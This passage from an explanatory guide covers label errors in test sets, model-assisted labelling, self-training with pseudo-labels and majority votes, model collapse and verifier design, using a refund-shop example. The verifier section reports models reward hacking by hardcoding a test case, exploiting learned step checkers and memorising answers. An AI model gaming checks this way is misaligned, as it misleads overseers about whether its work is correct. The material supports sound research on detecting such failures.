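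The most direct remedy is to accept a small random share of the cases that the model would decline and record what happens. This costs a little money for refunds, but it may be too risky for bail or large loans. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers, since one loan officer may have accepted the kind of applicant that another declines. This method fails if one model now makes every decision.

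Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst case instead. The lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance that each declined applicant would have repaid, then trains the model using whichever value in that range is least favourable to it. This keeps each retrained model within a fixed distance of the one that complete data would have produced. The distance depends on how many people the lender declines and how far apart the limits are, so the method helps little if the lender knows almost nothing about the people it declines.

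### How shared errors reverse a ranking

Wrong labels do the most damage when the shop uses them to choose between models. Suppose its test set has 1,000 requests, and an earlier model gave 50 of them the wrong label. The shop compares a related model, perhaps a newer version of the earlier one, with an unrelated model from another company.

| | Related model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 920 | 960 |
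| Truly wrong | 80 | 40 |
| Errors that match a wrong label, so earn a point | 40 | 5 |
| Right answers that contradict a wrong label, so lose a point | 10 | 45 |
| Measured score | 920 + 40 − 10 = 950 (95%) | 960 + 5 − 45 = 920 (92%) |

The unrelated model makes half as many mistakes, but the shop would choose the related one, which would then propose the labels in the next round.

With two possible labels, the measured number of right answers is

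R + 2m − w

where R is the number of items the model truly gets right, w is the number of wrong labels and m is the number of those that the model matches. The last term is the same for every model, but m isn't. In this example, the related model comes out ahead if it matches more than 25 of the 50 wrong labels.

The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), which uses reference answers written by a model, relies on the opposite view. It argues that systematic errors in the reference answers "affect all models equally" and so leave the ranking intact. This is true only if m is the same for every model, which is roughly the case when errors are random. If the shop's 50 wrong labels were slips by tired staff, the related model would match about 4 of them by chance and the unrelated model about 2. Their scores would be 87.8% and 91.4%, both too low but in the right order.

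The benchmark's other defence is to use answers written by a model that shares no training pipeline with the models under test. This should reduce the overlap, but models from different companies can still give similar answers. Schroeder and colleagues found that Meta's Llama scored 0.44 against the unassisted people's labels and 0.62 against the labels of OpenAI's GPT-4.

Developers sometimes accept this risk because they have no practical alternative. Wahi's paper warns against using a model as the reference, but Wahi did so in one of the paper's benchmarks. People scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39, so most of the benchmark measures agreement with that model. Wahi says this openly and explains that there would otherwise have been no benchmark.

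Changing the reference labels can also change how useful an AI assistant appears. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a model trained on labels from the same public collection. Measured against the collection's labels, the model raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Three radiologists and trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing those labels and judged 23 borderline. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. Most of the original gain came from the borderline X-rays, where the model moved the students towards the collection's labels.

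This result shows that a measured benefit can depend heavily on how the reference treats unclear cases. It doesn't show that the collection was wrong, because the radiologists often disagreed with each other about the exact grade, and the model was not especially likely to repeat the labels they disputed.

### Label errors in well-known test sets

Test sets contained many wrong labels long before agents helped to write them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers checked each flagged item. The paper estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

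An initial check, which used a program to flag suspect labels, found errors in about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, probably the best-known image collection. Experts then reviewed a sample that included images the program had not flagged, and found problems with 16% of those. This suggested a total closer to 20%, although in more than half of the unflagged images with problems, the given label was right and another one also applied.

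Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, because the crowdworkers agreed on a different label for only 1,428 images, or 2.9% of the test set. On those images, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, came first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. This is partly because a model that matches a wrong label can't also match the right one. But it also means that the models with the best scores had reproduced more of the labelling errors. If such images had made up around 9% of the test set, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50.

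*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two test sets of sentences translated into formal logic and found so many errors and ambiguous items that scores on them were unreliable. The people who corrected the sets could not see the answers of the models being tested, so those answers could not influence the corrections.

### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

The program that Northcutt and colleagues used is based on a method called confident learning, which looks for labels that a model confidently disagrees with:

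1. Divide the data into parts. Train a model on all but one part, then have it predict labels for the part it hasn't seen. Repeat until every item has a prediction.
2. For each label, calculate the average probability that the model gives it on items that carry that label. If an item's probability for a label reaches this average, count the item as probably belonging there.
3. Compare the given labels with these probable ones to estimate how many are wrong.
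4. For each item, subtract the highest probability of any other label from the probability of the given label. Flag the estimated number of wrong labels, starting with the lowest results.
5. Have people check the flagged items.

Suppose a faulty kettle is labelled "opened" by mistake, and the model gives "opened" a probability of 10% and "faulty" 90%. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.8, so the method flags the label. This saves a lot of work, because people can check the flagged labels first, and these are a small part of the dataset. In the ten test sets, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong.

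The method fails if the new model makes the same mistake as the model that produced the labels. If the earlier model labelled every request containing the word "opened" as "opened", a new model trained on those labels will learn to do the same. It might give the request about the broken zip a 95% probability of "opened", for a result of +0.9, and the method will treat the label as safe. Dividing the data doesn't help, because the mistake appears in every part. The method also assumes that the chance of a particular error depends only on an item's true label, but here it depends on the wording of the request.

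The models from the ranking example show how much this matters. Suppose the shop simply checks every item where a model disagrees with the recorded label:

| Model used to look for errors | Items to check | Wrong labels found | Wrong labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related model | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Unrelated model | 80 | 45 | 5 |

If the shop used the related model and corrected what it found, the test set would contain 40 wrong labels, and the related model would match all of them.

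*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* also used a model to choose which items people should check first. This worked because the models it tested rarely flagged correct items. The paper advises confirming on a small sample that this holds before using the approach elsewhere. A model that rarely flags correct items can still miss errors, so the sample should include items it did not flag.

### The case for model-assisted labelling

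Labelling by hand is slow and produces errors. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could help people with a difficult task, finding and grading the side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. Seventeen clinical research staff reviewed some notes alone and others with the agent's suggestions, which cost about two cents per note. With the suggestions, the median time fell from 428 to 242 seconds and the odds of a fully correct answer rose by 45%, although the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to a doubling.

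Agreement between the staff rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the overall accuracy of the severity grades didn't change significantly. Consistency is useful in a clinical trial, where everyone should give the same reaction the same grade. But people who see the same suggestions tend to agree, so the increase in agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

Models are also good labellers. According to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), early studies found that language models could match or beat crowdworkers on fairly objective tasks, such as finding names in a text. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites one study in which ChatGPT-3.5 beat crowdworkers but not trained annotators, and another in which ChatGPT-4 beat both. Current models are much stronger, so they probably match trained annotators on many more tasks.

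Models can also catch what human annotators miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what a text reveals about its writer, a model found examples that annotators had overlooked while labelling more than 10,000 items. A model can also mark where its own suggestions are likely to be wrong. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) asked 120 people to correct boxes that a program had drawn around objects in street scenes. Those who could see where the program was unsure of a box's position worked faster and drew more accurate boxes. Marking uncertainty won't help people catch errors that the program makes confidently.

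Assisted labels can therefore be more accurate than unassisted ones and still be worse for comparing models. Suppose the shop's staff mislabel 5% of requests when they work alone, and the model mislabels 3%. Even if reviewers accept every suggestion, the assisted labels contain fewer errors. But Beck and colleagues cite earlier research which found that errors are more systematic in model-assisted labels and more random in unassisted ones. Related models are likely to repeat the systematic errors and have them marked correct. The shop could reasonably train on assisted labels, but it should test on labels that people chose without seeing a suggestion.

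*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes a compromise for judging long written answers. Experts decide which facts a good answer must contain before they see a model's judgments, and a model then does the repetitive work of looking for those facts in each answer.

### A labelling procedure

In blind labelling, people choose a label before they see any suggestion. This takes more work than reviewing suggestions, so the procedure below uses it only for the test set and a random share of everything else.

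1. Set the test set aside before any model proposes labels. Have at least two people label each item blind, and settle disagreements by checking the evidence, such as the returned goods. Don't use these items for training, for adjusting instructions or for choosing examples to show a model.
2. Draw a random share of the remaining items and have people label these blind too. Choose people who haven't recently been reviewing the model's suggestions, because its influence can persist.
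3. Lock each blind label before showing the annotator what the model proposed. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, did this when it compared human judgments with automatic ones. Annotators can then help to explain the differences without changing their first answer.
4. For all other items, let people review suggestions, but make accepting one take as much effort as changing it. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a tool for testing AI applications, reviewers have to pick a label from the full list and can't simply approve the model's choice.
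5. Record whether the annotator saw a suggestion, and which model made it.
6. Report the model's agreement with the reviewed labels and with the blind labels separately, along with the agreement between blind annotators.

Suppose the shop's model agrees with 96% of the reviewed labels but only 88% of the blind ones, and two blind annotators agree with each other 94% of the time. Since the shop chose the blind items at random, the 8-point gap probably comes mostly from reviewers following the model's suggestions. A single figure for the whole dataset would be close to 96%, because most of the labels were reviewed.

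The shop should report kappa as well as the raw percentage. If p is the share of items on which two labellers agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

In *RITE*, the automatic judge and the human majority agreed on 76 of 100 runs, but they would have agreed on about 65 by chance because both judged most of the runs successful. Kappa was therefore only 0.32.

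The choice of items also affects measured agreement. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, compared a Claude model's scores with those of blind annotators. On items drawn at random, the kappa between the model and the annotators was 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the annotators themselves. On items chosen for disagreement, it was 0.24 between the model and the annotators and 0.67 between the annotators. Disputed items are useful for finding what goes wrong, but only the random ones give a fair estimate for the whole dataset.

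## Training a model on its own outputs

In self-training, a model labels new data or judges its own answers, and the next version of the model learns from the result. Unlike in a labelling loop with human reviewers, nobody checks the labels or judgments before the next version learns from them, so the model's current predictions automatically become the baseline.

Developers train models on their own outputs because true labels cost money and, for very hard problems, there may be nobody who can supply them. This often improves a model a great deal, but it can also make the model increasingly certain of its mistakes. Both can happen in the same training run.

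### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

A pseudo-label is a label that a model produces and then uses as a training target. Suppose the online shop has 500 refund requests that staff labelled "opened" or "faulty" after inspecting the goods, and 50,000 requests without labels. It could train a model like this:

1. Train on the 500 checked requests.
2. Have the model give each unlabelled request a probability for each label.
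3. If the higher probability reaches a confidence threshold, such as 95%, use that label as a pseudo-label. Leave the other requests out for now.
4. Train on the checked labels and the pseudo-labels together.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model.

Training in step 4 tries to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = Σ −log p(checked label) + w × Σ −log p(pseudo-label)

Here p is the probability the model currently gives to a label. The first sum covers the checked requests, the second covers the unlabelled requests that pass the threshold, and w sets how much a pseudo-label counts.

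If the model gives the earlier request about the broken zip a 95% probability of "opened", the request passes the threshold with the wrong label. Its loss is about 0.05 and would be zero at 100%, so training raises the probability. In the next round the request passes more easily, and similar requests that were at 90% may now pass too. The second sum can't correct the mistake, because its labels come from the model. A higher threshold removes more of the uncertain guesses but not errors the model is sure of.

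Only the checked labels can correct the model's mistakes. With two possible labels, each example changes the model's score by the difference between its target and the current probability. If the model gives "opened" a probability of 95%, a pseudo-label of "opened" raises the score by 0.05, while a checked label of "faulty" on a similar request lowers it by 0.95. One checked label therefore offsets 19 pseudo-labels. But the shop has 100 unlabelled requests for every checked one, so the pseudo-labels can still outweigh the checked labels when a mistake is common.

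Arazo, Ortego and colleagues gave an early account of this problem, which they call confirmation bias, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019). Their version of pseudo-labeling has no threshold and trains the model on its full set of probabilities instead of a single label. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of ten kinds of object, and tried two remedies.

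One remedy is to blend pairs of photos and their labels, so that a mix of 70% cat photo and 30% truck photo is labelled "70% cat, 30% truck". A network trained on such blends is less likely to predict any label with complete certainty. The other remedy is to put a minimum number of true labels in every batch, the group of images the network learns from at one time. With 500 true labels among 50,000 images, a batch of 100 contains one on average. Repeating the labelled images raised this to 16.

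| Method | Error with 500 true labels | Error with 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels in each batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixed examples | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Repeating the true labels more often doesn't always help. With 64 true labels in each batch, the error for 500 labels rose to 19.4%, probably because the network saw the same few images too often. How well the remedies worked also depended on the network's design. Another design still had an error of 29.5% with both remedies, and its error fell to 10.9% only when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training and altered the images more.

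The final version misclassified 8.8% of test images, compared with about 38–44% for networks trained on the 500 true labels alone. So pseudo-labels were very useful once the errors were limited.

Later methods mostly changed how a prediction qualifies as a pseudo-label. FixMatch (2020) takes the label from the model's prediction on a lightly altered copy of an image, keeps it only if the model's confidence is above a high threshold, and trains the model to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. FlexMatch (2021) adjusts the threshold for each class so that difficult classes aren't left out. These methods need far fewer true labels, but they add no outside evidence about the broken zip.

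### Majority votes as rewards

Language models that solve problems learn largely through reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem several times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. The reward normally depends on a known correct answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced that answer with the model's own majority vote:

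1. Sample 32 solutions to a maths problem.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each solution that reaches this answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the model, then repeat with new problems.

A majority is often more accurate than a single attempt. If there are two possible answers and each of n attempts is independently right with probability p, then for odd n the majority is right with probability

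Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula and notes that it approaches 100% as n grows, provided p is above 50%. With 15 attempts, a model that is right 60% of the time wins the vote on 79% of such problems. On problems where it is right 40% of the time, it wins only 21%, and more attempts make this worse.

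Training then makes the majority answer more likely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an update that fully optimised the reward would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Real updates raise the odds by less. If each update doubles the odds, a model that gives a wrong answer 60% of the time will give it 75% of the time after one update, 86% after two and 92% after three. As long as the same answer stays in the majority, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not it is right.

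He and colleagues also trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, this time rewarding confident answers. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its original answer. In the other three the answer changed, twice for the better and once for the worse.

This reward depends only on agreement, so a model can earn all of it by giving the same answer to every problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) shows a model doing nearly that. Its reasoning steps were correct, but it then wrote "0" as the final answer because its attempts had come to agree on "0".

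### When majority votes help and when training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. On two of the training sets, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on true answers, and the model's accuracy roughly doubled at its peak.

On the third and harder set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the performance achieved by training on true answers. It then fell sharply while agreement jumped. By the end, the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Training for longer on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

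He et al. tried five self-generated rewards and many settings with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Nearly every combination first improved the model and then made it worse. Even the most stable settings they found collapsed after about 1,000 updates. One reward, which favoured probable text, failed by making answers ever shorter, and two that favoured low uncertainty failed by making the model repeat itself.

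Collapse is not equally likely everywhere, though. These experiments varied four conditions:

| Condition | Stable or helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems (He and colleagues) | 32 or 128, over 600 updates | 512 or more |
| Difficulty (Shafayat and colleagues) | easiest third of DAPO, over three passes | all of DAPO |
| Source of the votes (Shafayat and colleagues) | a fixed copy of the starting model | the model as it changes |
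| Model's earlier training | specialised in mathematics | general models in most tests |

The last row comes from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026). When trained with majority votes, only the models specialised in mathematics improved on maths and science problems. A general Qwen model made temporary gains in science but collapsed after 500 updates. Majority votes did help a small Llama model after the researchers had trained it further, first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with verified answers.

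Like a monitor's frozen baseline, votes from a fixed copy of the model can't get worse if the model collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that these votes worked about as well as votes from the current model. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that fixed votes were nearly as accurate as current ones, but that the model learned much less from them. The two groups used different models and training lengths, so a developer would have to test how well fixed votes work for their own model.

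The small-dataset result is encouraging for test-time training, in which a model trains on the problems it has to answer. When He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without otherwise changing much. In an extreme test, they trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became certain of the wrong answers but still got better at other problems.

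### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation for that odd result. Each update trains the model on a batch of many problems and changes parameters that all the problems share. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Correct votes push the parameters in a common direction and add up, while wrong votes mostly cancel if they push in unrelated directions.

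To test this, the researchers scored the same responses with different rewards and used cosine similarity to compare each resulting update with the update from true answers. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they point in opposing directions.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
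| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, some flipped by a shared rule | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| True answers, some flipped by a shared rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, some flipped by a shared rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The value above 1 is due to estimation error. The shared rule flipped the rewards for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. One reward in five was wrong in both the second and fourth rows, but the random errors didn't change the direction of learning, while the systematic errors left almost none of the update in the correct direction. Random errors only slow learning. If each reward flips with probability ε, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times its proper size, or 40% when ε is 30%.

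So the shop's model could still train a better successor if it mislabels scattered requests for unrelated reasons. But if it labels every request containing the word "opened" as "opened", it repeats the same error, and training on those labels would strengthen that error.

Training on majority votes can correct wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. Of 134 difficult test problems, 66 had a wrong majority before training, and 13 of those had a correct majority after 20 updates. On a broader set of 500 problems, training on votes raised the accuracy of the majority from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%.

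Those runs were short, so they explain early gains better than later collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models the collapse mathematically, using N problems that share one parameter, such as a general preference for a particular answer. Each problem settles on its own majority answer at a speed proportional to 1/N, because training is split among the problems. All of the problems contribute to the shared preference, so it grows at a speed that doesn't depend on N. With more problems, the shared preference therefore has longer to grow before the individual answers settle.

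In Ding's simulations, collapse began when

λ² × N × G ≈ 2.6

where λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. For a model that begins about 62% sure of each answer, G is about 0.51. If λ were 0.1, the limit would be around 500 problems, and if λ were 0.2, around 125. These values of λ are only illustrations, so a developer can't use the formula to choose a safe dataset. It does explain why the same method could work on 128 problems and fail on 512.

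Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory ranked the runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often they would collapse. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive updates were almost unrelated but built up slightly faster than they would by chance. A weak shared error could therefore be harmless over 20 updates but matter over 1,000.

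### Refitting a model to its own samples

Researchers also use "model collapse" for a slower loss when models learn to imitate data from earlier models. It can happen without any reward or wrong labels.

Suppose a shop records how many days customers wait before returning goods, and the figures follow a normal distribution. Someone fits a normal distribution to 100 of them, draws 100 artificial figures from the fit, fits a new distribution to those, and so on. The standard estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the mean of the distribution it came from, so with 100 figures the expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation.

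| Generation | Expected variance | Variance in a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% |

A typical run ends with less variance than the expected value because a few runs keep a high variance and raise the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance of a typical run still shrinks to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that with the standard estimate the variance eventually reaches zero.

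The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation after 100 generations. Unusual cases disappear first. Originally, about one customer in 22 was more than two standard deviations from the mean. With the variance at 37% of its original value, and ignoring the drift, only about one artificial customer in 1,000 is that far out. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that speakers of less common languages and marginalised communities could suffer earlier because their data often lie in the tails of the distribution.

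Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained successive generations of simple statistical models, image generators and language models, each on the previous generation's output, and the rare parts of the original data gradually disappeared from the output.

Larger samples slow the loss. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that increasing the sample size fast enough with each generation can prevent it. In the example above, doubling the sample each generation would preserve about 98% of the variance indefinitely, but by the twentieth doubling the shop would need over 100 million figures.

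### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that much of the earlier work discarded the old data in each generation, whereas developers usually add to their data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories, either replacing the stories with the previous model's output or adding that output to all the earlier data. With replacement, error on real stories rose every time, and a later model wrote of "Grandma's possibilitant". When the data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell.

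When the researchers replaced the stories with an equally large set of purely artificial ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the earlier result.

They also proved a limit for linear regression, which predicts a value from a weighted sum of inputs. Let V be the expected error after fitting the original data once. After n generations the error is

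n × V if each generation replaces the data

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × V if the data accumulate

If each model trains only on the previous model's outputs, the squared error after 100 generations is 100V, where V is the error from training on a single batch of the original data. If each new batch is added to all the earlier data, the error is 1.63V after 100 generations and can never exceed 1.645V, because the n-th batch makes up only 1/n of the data, which reduces its effect on the squared error to 1/n². The original data still help limit the error at generation 100, when they are only 1% of the total.

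The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that every generation adds the same number of items, and that the new noise is random with an average of zero. The last assumption matters most for an agent's mistakes. If every generation's labels are $1 lower than the previous model's predictions, the same algebra gives an average error after n generations of $1 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). That is about $4.19 after 100 generations, compared with $99 if each generation's labels replace the earlier data instead of being added to it. Accumulating data therefore greatly slows the growth of a systematic error, but the error keeps growing because the sum has no upper limit.

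The results were less clear for images. A generator of faces still got slowly worse with accumulated data and stopped producing details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which a different image model deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated. Keeping the original data is sensible and takes few resources, but it doesn't always prevent deterioration. Like a monitor's frozen baseline, it also preserves any error that was there at the start.

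### Checking answers with code and proofs

Self-training works best when something other than the model decides which outputs to learn from. Many answers are hard to find but easy to check. As He and colleagues explain, a program can run code against tests, check a solution to an integral by plugging in numbers, or pass a proof to Lean, software that checks every logical step. Unlike a majority vote among the model's answers, these checks don't weaken when the model's predictions change.

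Suppose the verifier accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If the model then learns to reproduce the accepted answers, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by s/f. With s at 90% and f at 5%, the odds rise 18-fold, so a model that starts with 30% of its answers right would reach 89% after one round. A perfect verifier would leave only right answers. A majority vote instead raises the odds of whichever answer the model already gave most often, even if it is wrong.

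This approach has been very successful. Ding calls reinforcement learning with checkable rewards a central ingredient in training today's reasoning models. Some of these systems also produce their own practice material. Absolute Zero creates programming problems without using any human-written problems or solutions, and its only reward comes from the results of running the code. AlphaProof trained on millions of mathematical problems that software translated into formal language, and a proof checker checked its attempts. Not every translation has to be faithful, because a valid proof of a mistranslated problem is still useful practice, even though it doesn't answer the original question.

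A model can sometimes act as its own verifier if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on puzzles in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, then judges whether its own expressions are correct. Around update 200 the judgments became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. For a version already trained to follow instructions, that rate went from just over 60% to over 80%. The version without that training succeeded with one wording of the checking instructions and failed with another, so this kind of verifier needs testing before use.

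### When the verifier is wrong

A model trained against a verifier learns to satisfy that verifier, including its mistakes. The verifier has become the baseline.

Suppose the shop trains a model to write refund code and accepts any code that passes a set of tests. At first 30% of the programs are right. Another 1% use a trick, such as recognising the $100 order in the test and returning the expected result for that order only. The remaining 69% are wrong in other ways. The tests accept 90% of right programs, all of the tricks and 5% of the other wrong programs. If each round trains the model to reproduce what passed, the mixture changes like this:

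| Rounds of training | Right programs | Tricks | Programs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 31% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 90% |
| 20 | 78% | 22% | 92% |
| 50 | 13% | 87% | 99% |

The first three rounds go well. After that, the trick gradually takes over because it passes slightly more often than legitimate code, and the pass rate keeps rising throughout. A verifier's error rate on the model's current outputs is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform after training. It matters more whether the model can find a type of wrong answer that reliably passes. Tests written by the same agent as the code are especially risky because they may contain the same mistakes.

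*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models were trained against learned checkers that score each step of a solution. The models learned to exploit the checkers, at first with trivial responses. With a differently trained checker, the trivial responses disappeared, but the model exploited that checker by putting its whole solution into one long step.

A check on the final answer can also pass bad reasoning. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama models reached perfect training scores faster than Qwen models on maths problems but improved less on new ones. Many of the Llama models' correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that the models had memorised the answers.

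Some verifier errors do little harm. In another experiment, the same researchers replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models performed about as well as with clean data when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong answers in maths and science, while the other combinations of model and subject performed worse at 50%. These errors were specific to each problem, like most wrong votes in the study by Wilson and colleagues. A verifier that repeated one mistake across all problems would probably do much more damage at the same error rate.

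### What to fix, what to measure and when to stop

Before the first round, developers should set aside an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with trusted labels that never enters training. They should keep a second such set for judging the final model, because choosing the version that scores best on the first set slightly inflates that version's score. Every round of training should include the original data, with a minimum number of true labels in each batch. Developers should also save the starting model and every later version, since returning to an earlier version is much easier than removing the effects of bad data from a trained model. If the verifier changes, they should score an old version with the new verifier too, so that results from different rounds are comparable.

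In each round, measure:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the anchor set | it stops rising or falls |
| Training reward minus true accuracy on the same items | the gap widens |
| Most common final answer across different problems | its share grows |
| Difference between the model's output probabilities and the starting model's | a sudden jump |
| Accuracy on rare kinds of item | it falls while the average holds |
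| Random sample of outputs that passed, read by a person | the same shortcut keeps appearing |

The gap in the second row can give an early warning. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, it grew from 9 to 15 percentage points within 20 updates of majority-vote training but hardly moved in training with true answers. Accuracy on the training problems was almost identical under the two methods for the first 15 updates. Measuring the gap requires true answers for a sample of the training items. This sample should be separate from the anchor set.

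The anchor set can be small. Shafayat and colleagues found a good stopping point with 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, and accuracy on their other test sets peaked at nearly the same time. With one attempt at each of 174 problems and accuracy near 50%, a single measurement has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. It therefore helps to sample several answers per problem and wait for two or three poor results in a row before stopping.

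Training should stop when accuracy on the anchor set has levelled off or fallen while the reward is still rising, and the developer should go back to the version with the best accuracy. Training should also stop immediately if unrelated problems start getting the same answer. At that point, more rounds with the same reward are unlikely to help, but new evidence might. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that adding true labels for selected items whose majority answer was wrong substantially reduced collapse. The experiment used the true answers to find those items. A developer without the true answers could instead have people or a separate verifier check the items where the votes are close, along with a random sample of those where the model is nearly unanimous.

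## Checking a baseline against evidence the agent did not produce

An anchor set helps in self-training because people labeled it and the model never trains on it. Anyone who accepts a test result, a firewall rule or a monitor's normal range also needs evidence from a source other than the agent.

### What makes evidence independent

Evidence about a baseline entry is independent if it meets three conditions:

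- It comes from a different source, such as the written policy for the shop's refund test.
- Whoever produces it hasn't seen the agent's answer. A colleague who works out the refund before looking at the test can't be drawn toward $80.
- Its errors are unlikely to coincide with the agent's. Another copy of the same model could read the policy for itself and still misread the same clause.

A team can easily arrange a separate source and a blind check, but it has to measure whether the checker and the agent make the same mistakes. Hiding the agent's answer, or who wrote it, does little to help if the same model does the checking. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images, with the name of the model that wrote each answer hidden. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. This held after the analysis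 adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers accepted each model's errors.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had models look for them. The model that wrote the material had an F1 score of 28.6% when it reviewed the material in a new session and 27.1% when it did so in the original session, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. It found fewer of the planted errors, and a smaller share of the problems it reported matched a planted error.

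### Comparing the sources of evidence

| Evidence | Example from the shop | How it could repeat the agent's mistake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | the policy says 90% | the agent edited the policy, or the reader misreads it in the same way | can be vague or out of date |
| Physical or financial outcome | a bank statement, or an inspection of the returned kettle | rarely | arrives late, and some cases never have an outcome |
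| Formal check | a proof that no refund exceeds the price paid | the agent wrote the rule | covers only what the rule states |
| Blind human judgement | a person works out the refund without seeing $80 | an ambiguous policy misleads both | slow and expensive |
| Second model | another company's model reads the policy | often | agreement is weak evidence |

A written requirement is the best starting point when there is one, and tests based on it avoid copying the program's behaviour. An outcome doesn't always show what should have happened. The bank statement would confirm that the customer received $80, but only the policy shows that the shop owed $90. A formal check is very reliable within its limits, but a check that refunds don't exceed the price would pass an $80 refund on a $100 order.

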